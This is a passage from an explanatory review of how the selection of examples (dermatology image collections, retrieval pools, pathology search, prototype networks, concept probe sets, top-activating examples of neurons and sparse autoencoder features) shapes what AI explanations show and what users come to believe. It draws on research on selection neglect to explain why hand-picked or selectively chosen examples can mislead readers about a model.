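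The labels that one dermatologist gave the images in SkinCon fit this account. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) compares light-skinned and dark-skinned patients with the same disease. The odds that an image is labeled for redness are about a sixth as high on dark skin (an odds ratio of 0.17), while the odds that it is labeled for darkened patches are about six times as high. Labels for scales and small bumps show no clear difference. The redness may have been hard to see in the photographs, or the dermatologist may have overlooked it. Either way, an analyst who collects SkinCon's examples of "redness" to define a concept will get few on dark skin.

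For *Skin of Color Representation on Wikipedia*, Kim, Wolfe and colleagues (2021) had three medical students rate the sharpness, resolution and lighting of 949 pictures of skin diseases. Pictures of Fitzpatrick types IV to VI, about a fifth of the total, scored 2.05 out of 3 on average, and the rest scored 2.03. This is weak evidence against the idea that dark skin photographs badly, because the students saw only pictures that somebody had already chosen to publish. If contributors hold every picture to the same standard, the published ones will look equally good even if many pictures of dark skin were rejected for poor quality.

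Editors may also reuse old pictures. A new edition costs less if it keeps the photographs from the last one, and older cameras may have recorded dark skin poorly. Reuse could explain why the mean skin tone in the textbooks Kihumba and colleagues studied barely changed in 13 years. But the mean would have been just as stable if editors had chosen new pictures the same way they chose the old ones, so this cause is also conjecture.

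It is well documented that AI researchers later reuse published pictures as data. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, the creators of Fitzpatrick 17k, a widely used dataset, added skin-type labels to images from existing atlases. *Skin-R1* (2025) describes a diagnostic model whose developers collected 220 exemplars from textbooks, each with a picture, a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* reports that MONET, a model that retrieves skin images by clinical concept, was trained on 105,550 image-text pairs from textbooks and the research database PubMed. AI systems can therefore inherit gaps in the published pictures even if no expert picks exemplars for them.

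### When the collection becomes a reference pool

A retrieval program set to find four similar cases returns the four nearest ones in its pool, however far away they are. Unless the screen shows the distances, it displays poor matches the same way as good ones.

Suppose a program compares cases by skin tone and lesion appearance, and combines the two differences into a straight-line distance. A patient with dark skin has a melanoma. The pool contains a melanoma on light skin that differs from hers by 4 units in skin tone and 1 in appearance, so its distance is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1. It also contains a harmless mole on dark skin that differs by 0 in skin tone and 3 in appearance, so its distance is 3. The program therefore returns the mole as the most similar case. If skin tone had half the weight, the melanoma's distance would fall to √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, and it would rank first,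 although its skin tone is quite unlike the patient's. The pool has no melanoma on dark skin. One that differed by 0 in skin tone and 1 in appearance would rank first with either weighting.

These numbers are invented, but real collections can have nearly as few relevant images. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) analyses 17,728 images from a public archive, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. It reports 223 melanoma images on the two darkest Fitzpatrick skin types, only eight of them on type V, and 2,937 on the other four types. The true number of melanomas is probably smaller, because these counts seem to include ordinary moles. They total 3,160, close to the 3,165 images in the paper's combined category of melanomas and ordinary moles.

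The skin types in that count are also doubtful, because software estimated them from pixel colours. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) tests such methods on computer-generated images with known amounts of pigment, and some of the estimates shift considerably with the lighting. So some of the 215 images assigned to type VI may be dim pictures of lighter skin. Better records would settle the matter, but the review of melanoma detection cites a check of skin-image datasets that found skin-type labels on only 2.1% of images.

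A hospital that wanted to fill the gap would have trouble finding material. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin examination with a magnifying lens, describes the published studies of darker skin as generally small and limited to part of the range of darker tones. The missing material includes pictures of acral lentiginous melanoma, a distinctive and dangerous form that disproportionately affects people with darker skin. Wikipedia had no picture of it on such skin when Kim and colleagues looked.

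No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have examined the reference pool of a retrieval or explanation tool in clinical use, so the claim that deployed tools have these gaps is an inference. The closest figures come from a 2021 count, cited by Kim and colleagues, of images on two reference websites that doctors consult. It found dark skin in 28.5% of the images on VisualDx and 2.8% of those on DermNet NZ. A pool built from VisualDx would therefore start with about ten times the share of dark-skin images as one built from DermNet NZ.

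### Matching the hospital instead of the disease

A search can miss the right case even when the collection contains it. The best evidence comes from pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from thin slices of stained tissue. Hospitals use different stains and scanners, which leave traces in the images. Search software usually measures how similar these images are with a foundation model, a large neural network trained on many slides.

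de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 nearest neighbours. They then divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre, adding up both counts over all the patches. If 30 neighbours in every 50 share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, this robustness index is 0.75. An index below 1 means that the neighbours have the centre in common more often than the disease.

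Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. When Phikon-v2's neighbours led to the wrong cancer type, the closest misleading neighbour came from the patient's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. A doctor would be shown these images as "similar cases".

Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) ran a more direct test in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*. They gave each model a reference image and two candidates, one showing the same kind of tissue from another hospital and the other showing a different kind from the same hospital. On lung cancer slides from a large American archive, five pathology models picked the matching tissue only 18% to 44% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. When all three images came from one hospital, the same models were right 63% to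 69% of the time.

The test is deliberately hard because the right answer always comes from another hospital. If a real pool included many cases of the patient's disease from the patient's own hospital, a search would often find one of them. The danger is greatest when the disease is rare or the hospital contributed few cases. Results also varied with the data, and four of the five models beat chance on one set of breast cancer slides. General-purpose AI models that compare images directly did better on the lung slides, but the best reached only 59%.

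An expert who approves the slides one at a time is unlikely to notice the problem, because each slide may be an excellent example of its disease. The fault appears only when the program ranks the slides.

Researchers disagree about whether more training data makes pathology models more robust to differences between hospitals. Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit among their five models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a comparison of 20 models in which those trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), although none was fully robust. This larger comparison deserves more weight because it used PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 34 medical centres according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

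Changing how the model learns similarity can reduce the bias. Mazaheri, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking Loss and Sequestering Learning for Reducing Image Search Bias in Histopathology*, trained a search model to predict each image's diagnosis from similar images, excluding any from the same hospital. A separate program could then identify a lung image's hospital from the model's features 41% of the time, down from 73% with ordinary training. On images from hospitals not used in training, search accuracy for lung cancer rose from 67.9% to 72.8%, a gain of four slides in a test of only 81.

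## How does the choice of examples change the explanation or the model?

A retrieval tool that returns misleading "similar cases" doesn't change the classifier's prediction. But a prototype-based model uses its exemplars to compute the prediction, so a poorly chosen one can change the diagnosis as well as the explanation.

### One exaggerated prototype

Suppose a model sorts skin lesions into moles and melanomas by size alone. Moles average 10 millimetres and melanomas 20. Sizes in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres. The model stores one prototype for each class and gives a new lesion the label of the nearer prototype.

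If both prototypes are average members of their class, the boundary falls halfway between them, at 15 millimetres. That is 1.25 standard deviations from each average, so the model misclassifies about 10.6% of the moles and 10.6% of the melanomas. When the classes are equally common, no other boundary produces fewer errors.

An expert now replaces the melanoma prototype with an ideal example, a striking lesion of 28 millimetres. The boundary moves to 19 millimetres, just below the average melanoma, and the model misses about 40% of melanomas. For example, an 18-millimetre melanoma is close to the average for its class, but the model classifies it as a mole because it is 8 millimetres from the mole prototype and 10 from the melanoma prototype. Errors on moles fall to about 1.2%, but the overall error rate roughly doubles, to 20.7%, and nearly all the errors are missed melanomas.

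The effect on errors also depends on the other prototype. If the expert also picks an unusually small mole of 2 millimetres, the boundary goes back to 15 and the errors return to their original level, even though neither prototype is typical of its class.

Refitting the model's last step can also repair the boundary. Suppose the model compares squared distances and predicts melanoma even when the melanoma prototype is farther away, as long as the difference is within a learned allowance. At 15 millimetres, the squared distance is 25 to the average mole and 169 to the 28-millimetre melanoma, so an allowance of 144 puts the boundary back at 15. The predictions are then as good as they were with average prototypes, but the screen still shows a 28-millimetre lesion as the melanoma prototype, so high accuracy is no evidence that a model's prototypes are typical.

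### How part-prototype networks score an image

Models that work with photographs or scans usually compare parts of images. These part-prototype networks include ProtoPNet and the mammography model of Barnett and colleagues, which classifies the edge of a breast mass as clearly defined, fuzzy or spiky.

The mammography model turns an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describes each patch with 512 numbers. It converts the distance between each patch and each prototype into a similarity score. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest of the 196 scores, whereas the original ProtoPNet kept only the highest. It then uses learned weights to combine these averages into a score for each of three types of edge, and converts those three scores into a probability of cancer.

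A prototype starts as a list of numbers that matches no real image. During training, the software repeatedly replaces it with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that a doctor can see the prototype as part of an actual mammogram.

The similarity formula, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), strongly favours close matches. If ε is 0.0001, a distance (d) of 0 scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a distance of 10 scores about 0.1. The formula therefore implies that an ideal example few patients resemble would add little to most patients' scores, unless training changed the representation to bring those patients closer to the example. As with the 28-millimetre melanoma, ordinary members of the class would get too little support.

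### Marking the regions that matter

Barnett and colleagues trained this model with a penalty based on regions a radiologist had marked in 30 mammograms. The penalty discourages prototypes from responding outside those regions. It also grows when a prototype responds anywhere on an image of another class, which pushes the prototypes toward features that distinguish their class. The tree experts may similarly have preferred height because it separates trees from shrubs.

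The team began with five prototypes for each type of edge and pruned these 15 to 11. The pruned model classified 83% of 78 test images correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 92%. Without pruning, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.004 higher. According to Barnett and colleagues, the marked regions improved both the accuracy and the explanations. But "correct" here means agreement with one radiologist's labels, so predictions that reproduced that radiologist's habits would count as correct.

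The team's earlier decision to leave out 620 of the collection's 1,136 images of masses probably affected the exemplars more than the pruning did. Of these, 579 showed masses with obscured edges, which are a poor guide to malignancy. The other 41 had a type of edge too rare to learn from. These are reasonable grounds for excluding training cases, but the exclusions mean that no prototype can show an obscured edge, the most common type in the collection, and that the 83% doesn't apply to masses with obscured edges.

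### Rating and replacing prototypes

In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) had people directly judge the prototypes of networks that identified 200 species of birds. Six crowd workers rated each pairing of a photograph and a prototype from 1 to 5. A highlight showed the area of the photograph that the prototype responded to. The rating depended mostly on how well this area overlapped the bird, but raters could add or subtract a point according to how characteristic the highlighted body part was.

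Li and colleagues trained a second network on 500 of these ratings to predict how people would rate other pairings. Its comparisons between two pairings it had not seen matched the raters' about 90% of the time. The team used its predictions to move mediocre prototypes toward patches that people would rate highly. They replaced the worst prototypes with random patches from photographs of the same species, accepting a patch only if its predicted rating was high enough.

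Across six versions of the network, these changes cut accuracy from 76–80% to 50–63%. The team then retrained the networks around the new prototypes, and accuracy recovered to 78–80%, slightly above the original level in five of the six versions. As in the size example, the new prototypes made the boundaries less accurate, and refitting restored them. The average share of the prototypes' response that fell on the bird rose from 73% to 87%.

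People who judge prototypes one at a time can produce a poor set. Li and colleagues found that several highly rated prototypes ended up on the same part of an image because the ratings didn't account for duplicates. They also acknowledge that people may give low ratings to features that look confusing but help the model, such as texture or contrast. For example, a dermatologist might reject a prototype that shows a useful feature because no textbook mentions that feature, and the model would lose it.

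### Choosing among equally good models

Donnelly and colleagues' tool avoids retraining by preparing many models in advance. These models share the same network and prototypes and differ only in the weights given to each prototype. Many sets of weights fit the training data almost equally well, and together they form a Rashomon set.

The tool approximates the model's error near the best weights as a bowl that rises in every direction. The weights whose error stays under a chosen limit then form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each prototype. To remove a prototype, the user requires its weight to be zero, which limits the choice to a flat slice of the ellipsoid. Every point on that slice is an acceptable model without the prototype. If no point in the ellipsoid has a zero weight for the prototype, every acceptable model uses it, and the tool reports this.

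Donnelly and colleagues tested the tool on a network that they had deliberately misled. They put coloured squares on the training photographs of 100 bird species, a different colour for each species, and the network learned to rely on the squares. Thirty-one crowd workers then removed the prototypes that focused on a square, about 81 each on average. The researchers applied the same removals in four ways:

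| Method of removal | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the prototypes' weights to zero | −6.4 | 0.0 |
| Penalise their weights and refit the last layer | −0.6 | 8.4 |
| Choose another model from the Rashomon set | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| Retrain with an older debugging method | +0.8 | 93.7 |

The older method's results varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so it sometimes damaged the model badly. Simple deletion performed worst because nothing compensated for the missing evidence.

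Removing nine of the skin-lesion classifier's 21 prototypes raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. When the researchers overrode the tool's warning and removed a tenth prototype they disliked, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

That fall doesn't prove that the tenth prototype showed anything medical. The tool rates a prototype by how useful it is on the training data. If many melanomas in a collection have ink marks beside them, a prototype of ink is useful throughout that collection, and the tool will recommend against removing it. Results on test images from the same collection would support that recommendation. A dermatologist might still be right to distrust the prototype, because the marks could be absent from another hospital's images.

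In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues warned that deleting bad prototypes can leave the classes unbalanced. Suppose a classifier has five prototypes for moles and five for melanomas, all with equal weight. A photograph of a melanoma scores 2 against each melanoma prototype and 1 against each mole prototype, so the model classifies it correctly, with 10 points for melanoma and 5 for mole. A dermatologist then deletes three of the melanoma prototypes because they show ink. The same photograph now scores 4 for melanoma and 5 for mole, so the model classifies it as a mole.

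Refitting the weights could correct this if the class still has some sound prototypes. The skin classifier had 12 prototypes for seven types of lesion, so removing one more could have left a type with none. Experts may also delete more prototypes from one class than from another. Doctors tend to mark worrying lesions with ink, so an expert who removes every prototype with ink would probably remove more melanomas than moles.

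Few of the people who edited these models were experts. The radiologist marked mammograms, but crowd workers rated and removed the bird prototypes, and the machine-learning researchers pruned the skin classifier themselves. The experiments show how sensitive a model is to its exemplars, but not how much an expert's particular preferences would change it.

### When the expert edits only the display

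An expert cannot repair a model through a post-hoc explanation. Suppose a hospital summarises a finished classifier with 20 prototypes, each representing an equal share of the scans it labels as diseased. The classifier is responding to the disease in 14 of them and to marks left by one scanner in the other six. A radiologist reviews all 20, rejects the six as implausible and approves the rest.

The classifier still relies on scanner marks for about 30% of its positive results, but its users now see 14 prototypes that all look medically sound. The radiologist was asked for good examples of the disease and reasonably rejected the scanner mark, but this removed the only evidence on the screen that the classifier had a fault.

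Random selection would almost never hide the fault so completely. If the hospital dropped six prototypes at random, about four of the remaining 14 would show scanner marks on average, and the chance that none would is 1 in 38,760. Even a screen showing only four randomly chosen prototypes would include at least one with scanner marks 79% of the time. Under the radiologist's selection rule, the screen would never include one, however many of the approved prototypes it showed.

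In a prototype-based model, the same six deletions would change the calculation and might repair it. However, some removal methods do not fully remove prototypes. In experiments by Donnelly and colleagues, penalising the weights of removed prototypes and refitting the last layer did not always bring those weights to zero. The "removed" prototypes still contributed to predictions, and their combined weight grew as the researchers removed more of them. A display that omitted these prototypes would hide part of the calculation.

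The survey by Le and colleagues describes other models in which an ordinary classifier runs alongside the prototypes and also contributes to the prediction. If an expert deletes every prototype of a scanner mark from such a model, the classifier may still depend on the marks just as much. The display would then be wrong in the same way as the post-hoc one, even though the prototypes are part of the model.

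### The same model with different concept examples

Concept explanations require a probe dataset, and the choice of dataset can change the explanation as much as pruning does. To measure this, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) held the model fixed in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. Their model sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They explained it with two datasets in which people had labelled the objects in each image, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

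The first test used a simple method that predicts the model's answers from the labelled objects in each picture. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, but with Pascal they were plaything and road. For "cornfield", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. Someone who read only the Pascal explanations might refuse to use a model that would seem sensible from the ADE20k ones.

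Ramaswamy and colleagues next labelled 123 of the network's neurons, the units that each produce a single number, with the concepts that activated them most. Sixty neurons received very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" from ADE20k and "horse" from Pascal. Because a neuron can respond to more than one thing, they checked whether both labels might be partly right, and found that the label from one dataset usually scored below the accepted threshold in the other.

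They also applied TCAV, the method that turns a set of example pictures into a direction inside the network. For each of 32 concepts, they compared the directions from the two datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was only about 0.08, although each direction recognised its concept reasonably well within its own dataset. The similarity was 0.09 for "box" and 0.01 for "bag".

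Two directions can behave similarly even when the cosine between them is low. A network stores overlapping information, so different directions can pick out many of the same pictures. The hockey and cornfield results are easier to interpret because a reader would see those words.

The datasets differ in what their pictures contain. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, which may be why the explanation of a cornfield included a dog. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. They add that researchers have mostly used whichever datasets already had concept labels.

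In medicine, experts often make the probe dataset, as two dermatologists did for SkinCon. Two sets of skin photographs would probably resemble each other more than ADE20k resembles Pascal, so explanations based on them might differ less. But SkinCon has few examples of redness on dark skin. Even if each photograph is a good example, a direction for "redness" learned from SkinCon would mostly represent redness on light skin, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that a classifier ignores redness in dark-skinned patients.

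Some of the variation between any two sets of examples is due to chance, and a good test measures how much. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) does this for a tool that is fitted to sample texts and then translates a language model's internal state into the word it favours. With the model's internal states held fixed, versions fitted to English and to Chinese texts gave different top words for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Versions fitted to different texts in the same language differed on only 1% to 10%. The difference between languages is therefore far larger than chance, at least in that model.

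### The examples that activate a neuron most

Researchers often explain part of a network by listing the inputs that activate it most strongly. They select these examples by a rule, so this step doesn't depend on expert judgment, but the examples can only come from the dataset they search.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that what a neuron in BERT, an early language model, appears to do can depend on which texts the examples come from. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model and found the sentences that most activated particular neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences reported events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters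 pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list looks like good evidence of what the neuron does, but each suggests a different answer.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

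The annotators did equally well with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. Both found a pattern in 82% of the example sets for these directions. A clear theme among a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme, since a random direction would probably show one too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to several causes. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's internal space, so the most extreme sentences in one collection are far from the most extreme in another. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so a neuron's top ten sentences often come from one small cluster and share its topic, whatever the neuron responds to in general. Finally, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others, with one recording 1.6 per set and another 0.56.

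The lists also over-represent unusual sentences. Among the Quora questions, the 1% that lay farthest from the rest took 48% of all the top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. Like an expert who prefers ideal examples, the rule is biased toward extreme cases, which viewers may take as typical. But leaving out the most distant 10% of sentences did not remove the illusion, so outliers cannot fully explain it.

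The network may still contain stable concepts. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. That is far more pairs than chance would produce. But top examples are a poor way to find such patterns, because sentences that share one concept usually share others.

### Newer methods with the same weakness

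Researchers now often study features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning. One language model then reads the texts that activate a feature and describes what they share. Another model scores the description by how well it predicts the feature's response to other texts.

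van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed the examples that go into this process and looked at the scores. They studied samples of up to about 270 features in each of two language models, and measured reliability on a scale where 1 means perfectly stable scores and anything below 0.5 is poor. When they switched between four text collections, reliability ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, depending on the model and the scoring method. When they drew new random examples from a single collection, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.35.

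Some variation between collections is legitimate, because a feature that responds to computer code may have little to respond to in Wikipedia text. That reason doesn't apply to different draws from the same collection. Yet on three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as little as two random sets would. Two random sets of ten out of 250 features share 0.4 features on average.

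The descriptions changed less than the scores. For one feature, five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, but the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute this spread to the texts used for scoring. Their results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the BERT study does: the choice of examples strongly affects which features look well explained, but its effect on the explanations' meaning is less clear.

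A list of strong activations also cannot show which relevant texts fail to activate a feature. For each feature, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts resembling those that had activated it, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from texts that had activated it, compared with 83% for genuine activating texts, so bad imitations are unlikely to explain the failures.

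Those 82 are only 6% of the features, but misreading some of them could have serious consequences. A feature whose top examples are all harmful requests looks like a detector of harmful requests. If it responds to only a fifth of such requests, anyone who relies on it to detect them will miss most of them.

Stored lists of examples can omit a feature's strongest trigger. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature whose examples on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, did not include the programming keyword "endforeach". When the researchers tested words directly in short templates, that keyword activated the feature most strongly. This is a single case, and the keyword may well occur somewhere in the text the examples came from.

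Even when a rule picks every example, researchers still choose which features to show. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), sparse autoencoders typically learn between 16,384 and 262,144 features, but studies that inspect them by hand usually look at around a hundred, or at most about 0.6%. A random sample of that size would represent the rest fairly, within the limits of chance, but choosing features because their top examples fit a clear pattern would make the full set look more interpretable than it is.

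## What do users come to believe about the model?

People who look at examples beside a classifier's output usually draw conclusions about cases they can't see. From four photographs, they may judge how often the classifier is right, what it responds to, or whether it works for patients like them. These conclusions can be wrong if people ignore how the examples were chosen.

### How a careful reader would reason

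Suppose a screen displays some of a classifier's past cases, each with the classifier's answer and the correct diagnosis. A reader wants to use them to estimate θ (theta), the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. If the screen drew its cases at random, a case x would appear with probability p(x|θ), meaning the probability of x for a given value of θ. But suppose an expert chooses the cases, and shows a case like x with probability s(x). The probability that a displayed case is x then becomes

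p(x|θ)s(x) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of p(x|θ)s(x) over all possible cases, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A careful reader uses this formula to work out which values of θ fit the display. A reader who uses p(x|θ) alone is treating the displayed cases as a random sample, a mistake known as selection neglect. If the expert is equally likely to show every case, s(x) cancels out and both readers reach the same answer.

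Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time, and the expert is a quarter as likely to show an error as a success. Out of 100 cases, the expert might show all 80 successes and five of the 20 errors. The classifier then looks 94% accurate (80 out of 85). A reader who knows the expert's selection rule can correct the estimate by counting each displayed error four times, which gives 80 successes and 20 errors, or 80%.

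A reader who doesn't know the rule has no such remedy. If 94% of the displayed examples are successes, the classifier could be right 94% of the time, with errors as likely to be shown as successes, or right half the time, with errors a sixteenth as likely to be shown.

If the expert never shows errors, every classifier looks perfect, so a careful reader would learn nothing about accuracy from the examples. A neglectful reader would grow more confident in the classifier with each one. Neglectful readers can also be misled about what the classifier responds to. The radiologist in the earlier case rejected every prototype with scanner marks. A reader who knew this rule would not count the 14 clean prototypes as evidence that the classifier ignores the marks, but a neglectful reader would count them as strong evidence.

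Most real displays are harder to interpret than these. A display of four "typical melanomas" doesn't show the classifier's successes and errors, so people can only guess its accuracy. The formula can only describe how a careful reader would treat what the pictures do show, such as lesion size or skin tone. Designers can also start from the right belief and look for examples that would lead a particular reader to it, as a method called Bayesian Teaching does.

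### Do people allow for selection?

Economists have used numbers, coloured balls and investments to test whether people make this kind of correction. None of their experiments involved explanations of AI, so applying the results to example-based explanations is an inference.

In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the six numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them more of the numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. After a guess of "above", it showed every remaining number over 100, and added lower numbers at random only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin. They earned money for accurate estimates.

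Suppose the six numbers are 130, 110, 150, 50, 70 and 90, which average 100. A participant sees 130 first and guesses "above". The computer shows 110 and 150, then adds one low number, say 70. The four visible numbers average 115. But the participant knows that the two hidden numbers are both below 100, so the best guess for each is 70. Including these guesses brings the estimated average down to 100.

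A control group had the same information, except that the screen displayed a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number. Compared with this group, participants who had to work out the hidden numbers gave estimates that leaned toward their first number. The bias remained even when they received some feedback about their performance. Few people corrected partially. Among those who used a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully or just averaged the numbers they could see. If users of AI explanations divide in the same way, some would be completely misled and others not at all, so the average belief would not describe any individual user well.

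Enke also investigated whether people ignored the hidden numbers because they tried to correct for them and found it too difficult, or because they never thought of them. Three further experiments support the second explanation. In one, the computer chose the visible numbers at random, so there was no slanted selection to correct for, but many participants still averaged only what they could see. In another, Enke made the visible numbers harder to average, replacing repeated 130s with numbers such as 104, 114 and 148, while keeping the hidden ones just as easy to work out. Participants spent longer on the problem and neglected the hidden numbers more. In the third, an on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut neglect by about half.

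Participants in Enke's experiment knew the selection rule, but users of an AI system seldom do. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much people knew about the rule. They gave each of 186 students a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. It showed the student every red ball drawn, but each blue one had only a 10% chance of being shown. The student then guessed how many red balls the urn contained and stated how confident they were.

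This rule makes urns look much redder than they are. If 40 balls are red, 40% of the draws are red, and the student sees all of them. The other 60% are blue, but the student sees only a tenth of those, or 6% of all draws. Red balls therefore make up 87% of what the student sees (40 out of 46). Even an urn with ten red balls looks about 53% red.

One group of 62 students knew the exact rule and guessed the highest number, 60 red balls, in 31.3% of rounds, close to the true rate of one in three. A second group knew only that some balls stayed hidden, and guessed 60 in 53.1% of rounds. A third group did not know that any balls were hidden, and guessed 60 in 56.6%. Knowing the rule almost eliminated the error, but a general warning that the sample might be incomplete made little difference, so disclosing the rule is an obvious remedy to try.

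The students' confidence did not reveal the problem, because it rose over the ten rounds in all three groups and did not differ significantly between them. Rising confidence was reasonable for students who knew the rule, because they could interpret the evidence they were gathering. The others often saw only red balls, although they knew that no urn was more than 60% red. They were still growing more confident in the last rounds, when their samples would have been almost impossible under random drawing. Training in statistics did not prevent inflated beliefs, and students who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to have them, because they applied the assumption of random sampling more consistently.

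López-Pérez and colleagues found no neglect among people who knew the rule, whereas Enke found a lot. Task difficulty probably explains much of the difference. Students who knew the rule for the urns could solve the problem by counting, since every hidden ball had to be blue. Enke's participants had to estimate each hidden number, combine it with the visible ones and, in the main experiment, do this for two sets of numbers at once. López-Pérez and colleagues also suspect that knowing the rule helps only when the inference is fairly simple. Working out what a dermatologist left out of an archive of 20,000 lesions is not simple, even for someone who knows that the dermatologist prefers striking ones.

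### Learning from other people's choices

In both experiments a computer applied a fixed rule. An expert who picks cases uses judgement, and may notice things that the user never sees. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, studied a similar situation with an investment game. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, which happens 16.5% of the time. Before deciding whether to invest, each participant saw only one of the dice. Participants could also see the results of past projects, but only those that somebody had invested in.

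Suppose earlier investors all looked at the second die and invested only when it showed 8 or more. A new investor sees a 7 on the first die and checks how past projects with the same first roll turned out. Half of them succeeded, but only 21% of all possible projects with a 7 on the first die succeed. The record is misleading because it leaves out the projects with a low second die, which nobody invested in.

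Barron and colleagues told participants exactly how the process worked, but the participants still relied heavily on the record and became overoptimistic. In a second experiment, the researchers compared each person's investments with their choices between lotteries with known odds, which showed whether the person had invested as though they held the correct beliefs or the naive ones. An overwhelming majority were at least partly naive. A simpler process reduced the problem but did not remove it.

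The bias also depended on who the other investors were. It became worse for naive participants when a computer that made unbiased decisions replaced one in three human players, because better investors leave a record that looks more favourable. By analogy, an expert who is good at spotting cases that a classifier handles well would produce a more misleading set of examples than an expert who chooses carelessly. The bias disappeared, however, when participants could recognise the features that had persuaded earlier investors. Users who can see what the expert liked about a case may therefore be harder to mislead, though nobody has tested this with explanations of AI.

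Professional experience may not help users much in accounting for selectively chosen examples. Barron and colleagues cite earlier work by Koehler and Mercer, in which both experts and novices failed to take into account that investment companies advertise only their best-performing funds. A dermatologist who knows melanomas well could make the same mistake about a classifier, because knowledge of the disease doesn't reveal which cases a developer or colleague chose to leave out.

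### Early studies with AI systems

Studies with AI systems are more relevant, but algorithms or researchers usually chose the examples. These studies show how people react to examples, but they don't establish how people would react to examples chosen by an expert.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers on nearly 1,000 participants. Two of them, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, used prototypes, which ProtoTree arranges in a decision tree. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and had to choose the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

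The researchers deliberately made it hard for participants to use their own knowledge. They hid the names of the predicted classes, and the prototype-based models sorted birds into species that few people can tell apart. The results therefore apply best to users who cannot check the answer themselves, such as a patient looking at a photograph of a mole.

Kim and colleagues also found that people and prototype-based models often disagreed about how similar a prototype was to the image. A poor match gives the user a reason to doubt the prediction. If an expert removed the prototypes that produced odd-looking matches, the explanations would probably become more convincing, whether the predictions were right or wrong. This is an inference, because participants saw the prototypes the models had learned, not a set edited by experts. Participants still valued explanations, and wanted a model without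 them to be 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate before they would choose it over one that had them.

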